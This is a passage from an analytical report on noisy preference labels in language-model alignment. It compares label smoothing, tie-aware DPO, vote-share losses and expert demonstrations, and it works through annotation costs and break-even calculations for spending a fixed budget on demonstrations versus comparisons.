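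Label smoothing has had little effect in tests. When Gao, Li and colleagues applied it on the assumption that 40% of labels were wrong, Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of labels cut DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2% without smoothing, and from 63.5% to 55.3% with it. This makes sense because smoothing shrinks the target gap but still favors the same response. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also compares several remedies with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, but a fixed flip rate doesn't reproduce the higher error rate of close calls.

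Tie-aware DPO needs annotators to mark ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) puts the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models into DPO. In the Rao–Kupper version, with a threshold of $\eta$, the losses for a pair with a winner and for a tie are

$$\text{winner: } -\log\sigma(s_w-s_l-\eta), \qquad \text{tie: } -\log\sigma(d-\eta)-\log\sigma(-d-\eta)+\text{constant}$$

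where $d$ is the score gap between the tied responses. The first loss has the same form as Llama 2's margin loss, but with one margin for every pair. The second is lowest when $d$ is zero, so DPO changes the probability of both responses by the same factor. This fits annotators who can't perceive a difference. It is less suitable if people see different winners and the dataset records their split vote as a tie.

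The margin can also depend on agreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, collect $n$ votes on a pair, of which $k$ favor the first response, and set

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l-m)$$

Ten votes split 5–5 give a margin of 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The researchers considered new human votes too expensive, so they sampled ten from Llama 3 70B. Their method therefore assumes that variation in one model's answers resembles disagreement among people. Because the formula uses the absolute difference in votes, the margin is also 1 when all ten votes contradict the original annotator, and training then pushes hardest toward that annotator's label.

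The method was tested on 150 pairs, for which three annotators estimated how ten people would vote. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on datasets used in training, and from 0.38 to 0.49 on new ones. Only 50 of the pairs came from new datasets, so the gain there could be due to chance.

A more direct approach is to train on vote shares, or soft labels. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers A, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

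$$-q\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(s_B-s_A)$$

Training on vote shares is label smoothing with a separate rate for each pair. A 3–1 vote gives a target gap of 1.1, and a 2–2 vote gives zero. Vote shares can reflect random error or differences in taste, but a share based on only a few votes is unreliable.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that an ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores. A distributional model can learn a separate spread of scores for each response, but comparisons alone don't determine the scale of that spread. For example, average scores of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same votes as averages of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

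Fang and colleagues' solution adds two labels to each response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. If its quality follows a normal distribution, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2. Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets with divided preferences. But they generated the threshold labels with other reward models or language-model judges, so part of the estimated spread may reflect those models' errors instead of human disagreement.

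The methods treat an evenly split pair very differently:

| Loss | Data needed for each pair | Score gap that training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One label | Unlimited, in favor of the recorded winner |
| Label smoothing at 10% | One label | 2.2 points, in favor of the recorded winner |
| Tie-aware | A label that allows ties | Zero, if the annotator marks a tie |
| Agreement-based margin | One label plus several votes | Unlimited, in favor of the recorded winner |
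| Vote shares | Several votes | Zero |

An agreement-based margin doesn't stop the model from learning an arbitrary winner on an even pair.

### Keeping or dropping close calls

Dropping close calls makes the most sense when their labels are near chance and the two responses are almost the same. The model then has little to learn from them, and DPO may lower the probability of a good answer. Dropping them makes less sense when the responses involve a trade-off, because a dataset of obvious winners can't show how people balance accuracy against brevity.

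Researchers get different results partly because they remove different pairs. Gooding and Mansoor choose which pairs to remove using disagreement among people; Lin and colleagues use the gap between a reward model's scores; Gao, Li and colleagues use prediction loss; and Pang and colleagues use ratings by language models. A pair can be close by one measure and clear by another. The amount of data also matters, since discarding half of 61,000 pairs still leaves far more than any of Gooding and Mansoor's training sets contained.

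The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion. OpenAI judged its low-confidence labels by their effect on reward-model accuracy, while most of the selection studies judged the final model's answers. Lin and colleagues found a large improvement in the final model's answers but almost none in reward-model accuracy. Language models made most of the judgments of final answers, and their bias toward long answers can make a selection method look better than it is.

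Having a second annotator label a sample of close pairs is a poor way to detect a weak signal in the labels. If labels are right 60% of the time, two annotators agree on just 52% of pairs, and it would take about 2,400 double-labeled pairs to distinguish that from guessing. A more direct test is to train one model with the close calls and one without them, then have people compare the two models' answers. A third model, trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered data, would show whether any difference came from the close calls or just from the amount of data.

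## How consistent expert-written demonstrations are

Developers can avoid having annotators choose between responses of nearly equal quality by paying experts to write answers for the model to imitate. Experts also vary, but their inconsistency is harder to measure than disagreement between annotators picking the better of two responses, because two experts can write equally good answers to the same prompt that share few words. Developers also tend to collect only one demonstration per prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

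### Why shared wording is a poor measure

For their HREF benchmark, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a human-written answer could help identify the better of two model responses. One method chose the response that shared more words and phrases with the human answer. The table shows how often its choice matched the annotators'.

| Task | Random choice | More wording shared with the human answer | Another annotator |
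|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 46.3% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| Summarization | 50.1% | 55.0% | 63.4% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 41.1% | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| All 11 tasks | 48.2% | 60.3% | 67.0% |

Shared wording works almost as well as another annotator when a supplied text determines the answer, but it is only slightly better than chance for brainstorming and summarization.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had the same problem when they trained InstructGPT on demonstrations. After one pass through the data, the model got worse at predicting the exact words of demonstrations it had not seen. They still trained it for 16 passes, because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

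### Better ways to measure consistency

One option is to have two experts answer the same prompts and ask other experts to compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. The win rate alone isn't enough, because if one expert does much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest, each wins 50% of the time even though the quality of their answers varies widely.

Agreement among the graders is more informative because it tends to fall as two answers get closer in quality. Low agreement is a bad sign for preference labels, but here it suggests that the two experts write equally well, though it could also mean that the graders have different tastes.

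Another option is to score each answer against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. The spread of scores then reflects differences between raters as well as between answers, but having two people rate every answer can separate these sources of variation. Suppose each rater's scores for answers to the same prompt have a variance of 1.5, and the covariance between the two raters' scores is 0.5. If their errors are independent, a third of the variation comes from the quality of the answers.

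In *DRInQ* (2026), a study of implied meaning in conversation, 16 people wrote short texts for 64 items, and raters scored the texts on five qualities. Three people wrote for each item, which makes it possible to separate differences between writers from differences in item difficulty. But the writers were screened crowdworkers, not experts, and they spent about two minutes on each text.

Before hiring labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI scored candidates' written answers to a few sensitive prompts from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. A candidate could reach that average with uneven work, for example by scoring 7, 7, 7 and 3.

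Writers can have consistent habits that are weak evidence of quality. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained small models to reproduce annotators' written explanations. Training separately on each annotator's explanations, instead of on everyone's together, raised a measure of shared wording from 0.244 to 0.283 for one model and from 0.229 to 0.271 for another. Accuracy barely changed for the first model and fell by 6 points for the second.

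Very similar demonstrations from different people may be a warning sign, because the same language model could have written them. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites research by Veselovsky and colleagues in which 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. Experts may use them more or less often.

### The demonstrations behind InstructGPT and Llama 2

InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 demonstrations, of which 11,295 answered prompts written by contractors and 1,430 answered prompts from customers. The validation set had another 1,653. The contractors probably wrote fewer separate answers than these totals, because the researchers turned some instructions into several training examples by varying the sample questions and answers in the prompt.

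Most of the demonstrations were also short. Half of the answers to contractors' prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. Even a careful study of their consistency would therefore provide little evidence about how consistently experts write long answers.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540. Touvron and colleagues report that their results improved notably when they set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used fewer, better ones from their own vendors. They also found that demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models. This is some evidence that writing quality varied, but they give no figures, and the vendors' prompts may also have differed, since Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers.

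The researchers then compared 180 human demonstrations with answers from the model trained on such data. They found the model's answers "often competitive" and decided to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. They don't say how often the model's answer was better or whether the judges knew which answers came from the model. Even with perfect judges, 180 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points around an even split. The result could also mean that the demonstrations weren't very good.

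Touvron and colleagues also make a broader case against demonstrations. They argue that even skilled annotators' writing varies a lot, that the model learns from their poorly written answers too, and that the best annotators' writing ability limits how good the model can become. They add that people are "arguably" more consistent when comparing two answers.

The Llama 2 paper didn't test whether people compare answers more consistently than they write them. The evidence it offers is that the model's lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared as training on comparisons continued. But those scores came from the reward model and don't measure how consistently people wrote or compared answers. The reward model also did little better than chance on the closest pairs, which is a reason to doubt that people compare similar answers consistently.

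A fair test would have the same people both write and compare answers to the same prompts. Even then, an agreement rate of 65% and a one-point spread in writing quality wouldn't be directly comparable, because they are in different units.

### Do poor answers and the best writers limit the model?

The argument about poor answers follows from the SFT loss, which gives every demonstration equal weight. Stiennon and colleagues make the same point and add that the loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

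Suppose 20% of demonstrations are bad in the same recognizable way, and a single word determines whether a good or bad answer follows. A model that matches the data perfectly will give a bad answer 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about 6%. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the likeliest word, so it never gives the bad answer.

Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their final evaluations because it worked better than higher temperatures. But if most writers make the same mistake, a lower temperature makes that mistake more common.

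A model that learns from many writers can sometimes be more accurate than any one of them. If each writer gets a kind of fact right 80% of the time and their mistakes are scattered, the most likely answer will nearly always be correct. Combining writers' answers is less likely to help with qualities such as humor or a clear argument, because many mediocre answers don't usually combine into an excellent one.

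### Model summaries against human-written ones

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the human-written summary in their dataset:

| Model | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Trained only on human-written summaries, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Also trained on comparisons, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Also trained on comparisons, 6.7 billion parameters | About 65%, after adjusting for length |

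Annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate them. After the model was also trained on comparisons, 45% of its summaries got the top score. The model surpassed its examples only after this second stage, which fits Touvron and colleagues' view, although that stage also gave it more human data.

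However, the human summaries came from the Reddit users who wrote the posts, not from experts. Those users wrote for readers who could see the full post, while the researchers judged a summary by how well it would inform someone who couldn't. In one example, a man asks for advice about his first date and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years without really dating. His own summary calls it his "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which could make a reader think he is returning to dating. The model trained on comparisons correctly described it as his first date ever.

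Reference texts can be poor demonstrations even in an established dataset. Reddit's reference summaries had this problem, and so did those in a dataset of news articles, where annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The researchers generally agreed when they checked this themselves.

### Experts against newer models

GDPval compares models against much stronger writers. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass an interview, training and a quiz. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

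The comparison may favor the experts, because each task came with its author's own work and went through about five reviews. Graders may also have recognized some of the models by their style, and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

GDPval can't show how consistent the experts were, because it doesn't compare several experts' work on the same task. When GPT-4o occasionally beat an expert, for example, the expert may have done poor work, or the graders may have made a mistake.

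The models in that study are now more than a year old. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI follow-up. This comparison with an older model doesn't show how often Astra beats an expert.

A language model judge wouldn't settle the question. All four judges in Lyu and colleagues' study strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones. Yet three of them agreed with people more often when they saw the human answer as a reference while comparing two other responses. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, although the smallest judge's fell. The human answers were also more useful references than answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Lyu and colleagues think the judges probably favored the style of model-written text, so the judges' preference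 isn't good evidence that the human answers were worse.

### What demonstrations can teach

A demonstration supplies a complete answer, which can include behavior the model would rarely or never produce by itself. Comparisons of a model's own outputs can reward only behavior that appears in them. If a model asks a necessary question in one of every 10,000 answers, annotators will see it in only about one of every 5,000 pairs, whereas an expert can demonstrate it immediately.

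Meta used 1,000 demonstrations to teach Llama 2 about time. The demonstrations included questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, along with the date of the question. Touvron and colleagues then tried dozens of examples and found that the model could consistently organize its knowledge by date. They think it had already learned much of this during pre-training, in which case the demonstrations mainly taught it to use what it had learned.

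Small sets of demonstrations can also outperform much larger collections. Ouyang and colleagues compared their demonstration-trained model with versions of GPT-3 trained on about a million examples each from two public collections, T0 and FLAN. The T0 version beat the demonstration-trained model only 27% of the time, and the FLAN version beat it 30% of the time. The demonstrations more closely matched what OpenAI's customers asked for, so better writing may not be the main reason they worked better.

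LIMA, a 2023 project by Zhou and colleagues, used only 1,000 curated examples. *REALM* (2026) cites it as evidence that a small, curated set can match training on far more data. But most of LIMA's examples came from online forums and how-to articles, so it is better evidence for careful selection than for expert writing.

REALM handles uneven quality in another way, by tracking who supplied each label and adjusting training for that person's expertise. It doesn't need comparisons or a separate set of correct answers. Keeping the most common of several labels, as projects often do, doesn't work for long answers because no two are the same. REALM wouldn't help if one person did both excellent and careless work on similar tasks.

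### Experts editing model drafts

Experts can also correct a model's draft instead of starting from scratch, much as Llama 3's annotators could improve the response they preferred. Two experts editing the same draft will probably produce more similar answers than two writing independently. But both may miss the same error, so their answers may be more consistent without being more accurate.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a related approach could save. In their calculation, an expert reviews a model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the entire task again. The expected time is

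$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the expert's review time, $H$ the time needed to do the task without help, and $w$ the model's win rate against experts. On average, $R$ was 109 minutes and $H$ was 404. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the approach is 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. With GPT-4o, it is slower than not using a model at all.

The calculation probably understates the value of editing, because an expert can often fix part of a draft without redoing the rest. If repairs took a quarter of the full working time, using GPT-5 would be about 2.3 times as fast. But the researchers didn't time experts editing drafts or check whether the edited work was as good. A useful trial would have several experts write answers and others edit drafts for the same tasks, then compare the average quality and how much it varies.

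### Bad demonstrations and flipped close calls

A bad demonstration usually does more harm than a wrong label on two nearly equal answers. Suppose an expert who could have written an answer worth 7 out of 10 writes one worth 3. A model that imitates it loses 4 points. If an annotator compares answers worth 7.0 and 6.8 and picks the worse one, a model that follows the label loses only 0.2 points. By this rough measure, one bad demonstration does as much harm as 20 such labels.

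Random mistakes in comparisons also tend to cancel out when the model learns from many similar pairs. Even if 45% of labels are wrong, the loss is still lowest when the better response scores higher, though only by 0.2 points. SFT has no equivalent correction unless developers filter the demonstrations or lower the temperature.

The difference is smaller when a demonstration is only partly wrong. An answer with one false date can still teach the model a clear structure and many correct facts. Flipped labels on nearly equal responses can also do serious damage when they share a cause, such as a preference for longer answers.

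The two kinds of error also need different checks. An expert reviewer can often spot a bad demonstration by reading it, and then fix or remove it. When an annotator prefers the worse of two nearly equal responses, both may look fine, and a second annotator may be just as unsure which is better.

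## What a fixed budget buys

One argument for preference labels is that choosing between two answers should cost less than writing one. Experts do charge much less for a comparison than for a written example, about a quarter as much by one estimate. At the crowdwork prices researchers usually cite, the two cost about the same. Whether a cheaper label is the better purchase depends on how reliable it is and how much data the developer already has.

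### What the published prices cover

Raghavendra and colleagues point out that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation. Researchers therefore use prices from other projects, which often paid for a different kind of work.

The usual price for a written example, $0.50 to $1.00, comes from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on building harder benchmarks. It reports that writing and checking one example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. ANLI cost more because its writers had to fool a model, and not every attempt succeeded. These examples are short sentences, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of a full chat answer.

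A common figure for the cost of a preference label is $0.67, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human labels with labels from language models. The figure is an estimate, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as what the researchers paid. It is based on the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and the average length of a Reddit post with two summaries, 304 words. At the same rate, comparing two 500-word chat answers would cost about $2.20, not counting the prompt.

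Banerjee and colleagues use a cost of $1.30 per human preference sample. They divided the $60,000 or more that Anthropic spent on crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples collected. But each sample was a whole conversation in which a worker tried to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five of these conversations, and workers could finish at least ten an hour.

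Pay also depends on where annotators live. Anthropic's workers could earn at least $15 an hour, while the crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09, at least twice their local average.

Lambert estimates more generally that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than $0.01. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all HelpSteer2 annotations. At that rate, labels bought for $0.67 each cost $1.34 per label kept.

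### Expert writers and expert comparers

GDPval's professional tasks give the clearest prices for expert work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's work on a task cost $361 on average and assessing a model's version cost $86. They multiplied the hours by each occupation's median wage, which they say is probably less than such experienced people charge.

| What the money buys | Price |
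|---|---|
| A written and checked sentence example, by crowdworkers | $0.50–1.00 |
| A comparison of two short summaries, at a 2023 list price | $0.67 |
| A conversation meant to provoke harmful behavior | $1.30–1.55 |
| A human preference label in 2026, Lambert's estimate | $1 or more |
| An expert's comparison of professional work | $86 |
| An expert's own work on the same kind of task | $361 |

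The expert prices are for unusually long tasks. Half of the tasks were worth less than $175, and the cheapest was worth about $13. OpenAI collected this work to evaluate models, and training data may need more or less checking.

A developer could lower the price per comparison by asking an expert to judge several pairs for the same task. The $86 is based on the time graders took when they first saw a task, which probably included reading the reference files. They would not need to read those files as closely for a second comparison.

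Having experts review GPT-5's drafts, using the review-or-redo approach described earlier, would lower the cost of a demonstration by only 15%, to about $307. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, calculates that review takes 27% as long as doing the task. Even if a model produced drafts instantly and experts accepted all of them, the process would be only about 3.7 times as fast as experts working alone.

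### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. At each budget, SFT examples made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the data.

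SFT alone worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preference pairs, often three for every demonstration.

The mix of data could matter more than the amount. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with 75%. The larger set had more demonstrations (15,000 versus 1,250) and more preference pairs (5,000 versus 3,750), so most of its extra demonstrations apparently did not improve performance.

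Using no demonstrations also worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The pre-trained model often answered a problem with a single number instead of working through it. DPO encouraged some reasoning, but the model didn't learn the required format, and its answers became long and rambling. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO raised performance on mathematics by 15–20%. A few demonstrations showed the model what an answer should look like, and DPO could then improve its answers.

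These results don't show that experts' demonstrations are worth less than human labels. For mathematics and instruction following, language models produced both kinds of data. For helpfulness, the researchers used responses from the HelpSteer datasets, which came mainly from language models. They used the highest-rated response to a prompt as a demonstration, or paired it with the lowest-rated one for DPO, which favors pairs that clearly differ in quality over nearly equal ones.

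Only the summarization test compared human-written answers with human preferences. Those answers were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and OpenAI had already found that such summaries were often worse than a model's.

### When demonstrations cost more

The comparison so far assumes that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also rescaled their results for mathematics and instruction following to simulate other prices. With GPT-4o, they had paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference pair, a ratio of about 2:1. They tried this ratio as well as 10:1, 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5.

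They conclude that heavy spending on SFT makes sense only when the budget is small or a demonstration costs much less than a preference label. For most prices, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest on preference labels.

For human data, they put the ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices they cite, $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a label, give a range of 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. GDPval's ratio for experts is much higher, at 4.2:1, but still within the simulated range, where it was best to spend most of a large budget on preferences.

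However, the simulations may overstate the value of human preference labels. In the mathematics task, GPT-4o scored responses using a rubric and the correct answer, so its labels were probably more reliable than human choices between two similar chat replies. A developer who pays the same price for noisier labels would benefit less than the simulations predict.

### Human and synthetic preferences at the same cost

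Banerjee and colleagues compared human preference data with synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter language model generated the synthetic conversations and responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose between the responses. A synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarization. With $1,000, one could buy 769 human samples or roughly 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness.

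The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of $100 to $1,000, first with SFT and then with DPO. For human data they added a budget of $13,000. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in existing human datasets.

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, more synthetic data helped little or hurt. Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget.

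Human data caught up with synthetic data only on helpfulness and only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but not for Olmo 3. On summarization, it never caught up. Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best synthetic result. Qwen 2.5 fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human samples, and needed about 6,000 to recover.

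Varying the assumed price of a human sample from $1.00 to $1.60 made little difference. Samples from HelpSteer3, the best human source in the study, may actually cost well over $1.60 each, because several people labeled each pair.

### Were the labels better, or the responses?

The human and synthetic datasets contained different responses as well as different labels. Banerjee and colleagues also used the preferred responses for SFT, so models trained on synthetic data imitated a system that could already answer requests. The experiment therefore can't show whether language models would have labeled the pairs in the human datasets better than human annotators did.

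The evaluation is another source of doubt. The automated judge agreed with two of the researchers 66–78% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other (80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarization). But its instructions for summaries strongly favored concise answers, which may have helped the models trained on synthetic data. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human preferences.

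*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 relabel the summary pairs in OpenAI's dataset, then trained one model on the AI labels and another on the human labels. People preferred the AI-label model's summaries to those of an SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-label model. The two models tied when compared directly.

However, the AI labels reflected human preferences less accurately. Reward models trained on them predicted new human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, so a dollar bought about 11 times as many AI labels as human labels.

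Lambert calls synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". A language model may make the same wrong choice repeatedly, so paying for more votes may not help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging 16 sampled judgments lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. Improving the labeling procedure can be a better use of money. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a multi-stage method raised the accuracy of AI labels by 9.75%, while the cost of labeling nine responses rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

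Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair, and those votes made up nearly all the cost of their synthetic data. For helpfulness, writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging them cost $1,053. On the average pair, 92% of the votes matched the majority, so most were redundant. Taking a few votes first and adding more only when those disagreed would have saved most of the money.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't improve results in either study. Human involvement didn't guarantee quality either. Banerjee and colleagues also trained models on preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, and every model performed worse than before training.

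Neither budget study compares expert-written demonstrations with human labels on responses of nearly equal quality, so the best available substitute is a calculation based on how much information each label provides.

### The cost of reliable labels

A label that is always right provides one bit of information about which of two responses is better, if each was equally likely to be better beforehand. A guess provides none. If annotators make errors independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, a label that is right with probability $p$ provides

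$$I(p)=1+p\log_2p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This differs from the earlier Fisher calculation, which measured how much a label reveals about the size of the gap. Under the earlier conversion, 65% agreement implies that labels are right 77% of the time, and 85% agreement implies 92%. The following table uses those accuracies for close and clear pairs, with a price of $0.67 per label.

| Labels | Accuracy | Information | Cost | Cost per bit |
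|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on a close pair | 77% | 0.23 bits | $0.67 | $2.93 |
| Majority of three on a close pair | 87% | 0.44 bits | $2.01 | $4.55 |
| One on a clear pair | 92% | 0.59 bits | $0.67 | $1.13 |
| Majority of three on a clear pair | 98% | 0.86 bits | $2.01 | $2.32 |

A bit of information costs about 2.6 times as much on a close pair as on a clear one. A majority vote of five labels on a close pair, which costs $3.35, is needed to match the reliability of a single label on a clear pair.

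Collecting three votes on a pair triples the labeling cost but doesn't triple the information, so labeling three new pairs once each gives more information for the same money if new pairs are free. They aren't free if experts have to write the prompts. Once a close pair costs more than about $0.77 to prepare, a majority of three becomes cheaper per bit than a single label. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the information from 0.44 to 0.52 bits at no extra cost, because a 3–0 vote is more reliable.

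Extra votes add much less if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

### The price at which demonstrations become the better buy

A demonstration contains far more than one bit of text, but no one has measured how much of it helps the model. Suppose one demonstration improves a model as much as $V$ labels on clear pairs, and that the value of labels is proportional to the information they provide. If a label costs $c$ and provides $I$ bits, a demonstration is the better buy when it costs less than

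$$V\times c\times\frac{0.59}{I}$$

For a majority of three, $c$ is the cost of all three votes and $I$ is the information in the majority verdict. The next table gives the break-even price when $V$ is 1; the price is proportional to $V$. The last column shows how many clear labels a $361 expert demonstration would have to be worth.

| What the developer would otherwise buy | Break-even at $0.67 per label | Break-even at $86 per label | $V$ needed to justify $361 |
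|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each clear pair | $0.67 | $86 | 4.2 |
| One label on each close pair | $1.73 | $222 | 1.6 |
| Three votes on each close pair | $2.69 | $346 | 1.0 |

If an expert demonstration is worth three clear labels, for example, comparisons are the better purchase when the pairs are clear, and demonstrations are better when the pairs are close. Demonstrations are better in every row if each is worth five clear labels, and worse in every row if each is worth less than one.

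By the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels, a developer needs 2.3 times as many labels for close pairs as for clear ones to get the same training signal, which is similar to the 2.6 times found here.

The calculation may still overvalue labels on close pairs, because it treats every bit as equally useful even though a mistake on a close pair usually reduces quality only slightly. If a bit from a close pair is worth half as much, the break-even prices in the last two rows double. Close pairs that involve a real trade-off, though, may be worth more than the calculation suggests.

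$V$ also changes as the dataset grows. Raghavendra and colleagues' results suggest that the first few hundred demonstrations are worth many labels each, while thousands more may add almost nothing. A developer with no demonstrations should therefore buy some even at a high price, but may not want more after reaching 15,000, even if they are cheap.

Demonstrations can also stay useful for longer. Developers may need new preference labels after each round of training, but Lambert explains that human-written answers don't have to come from the current model. If a demonstration can be used for two rounds and a label for only one, the break-even price doubles.

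If reviewers reject a quarter of experts' demonstrations as poorly written, each usable one costs $481 instead of $361. A demonstration would then have to be worth 2.2 labels on clear pairs, rather than 1.6, to be a better use of the budget than single labels on close pairs.

A developer could estimate $V$ by training one model on a set of expert demonstrations and several others on increasing numbers of comparisons, all starting from the same SFT model. People would then judge which comparison-trained model was as good as the one trained on demonstrations. At GDPval's prices, 1,000 demonstrations would cost $361,000, but the same test on short chat answers would cost much less.
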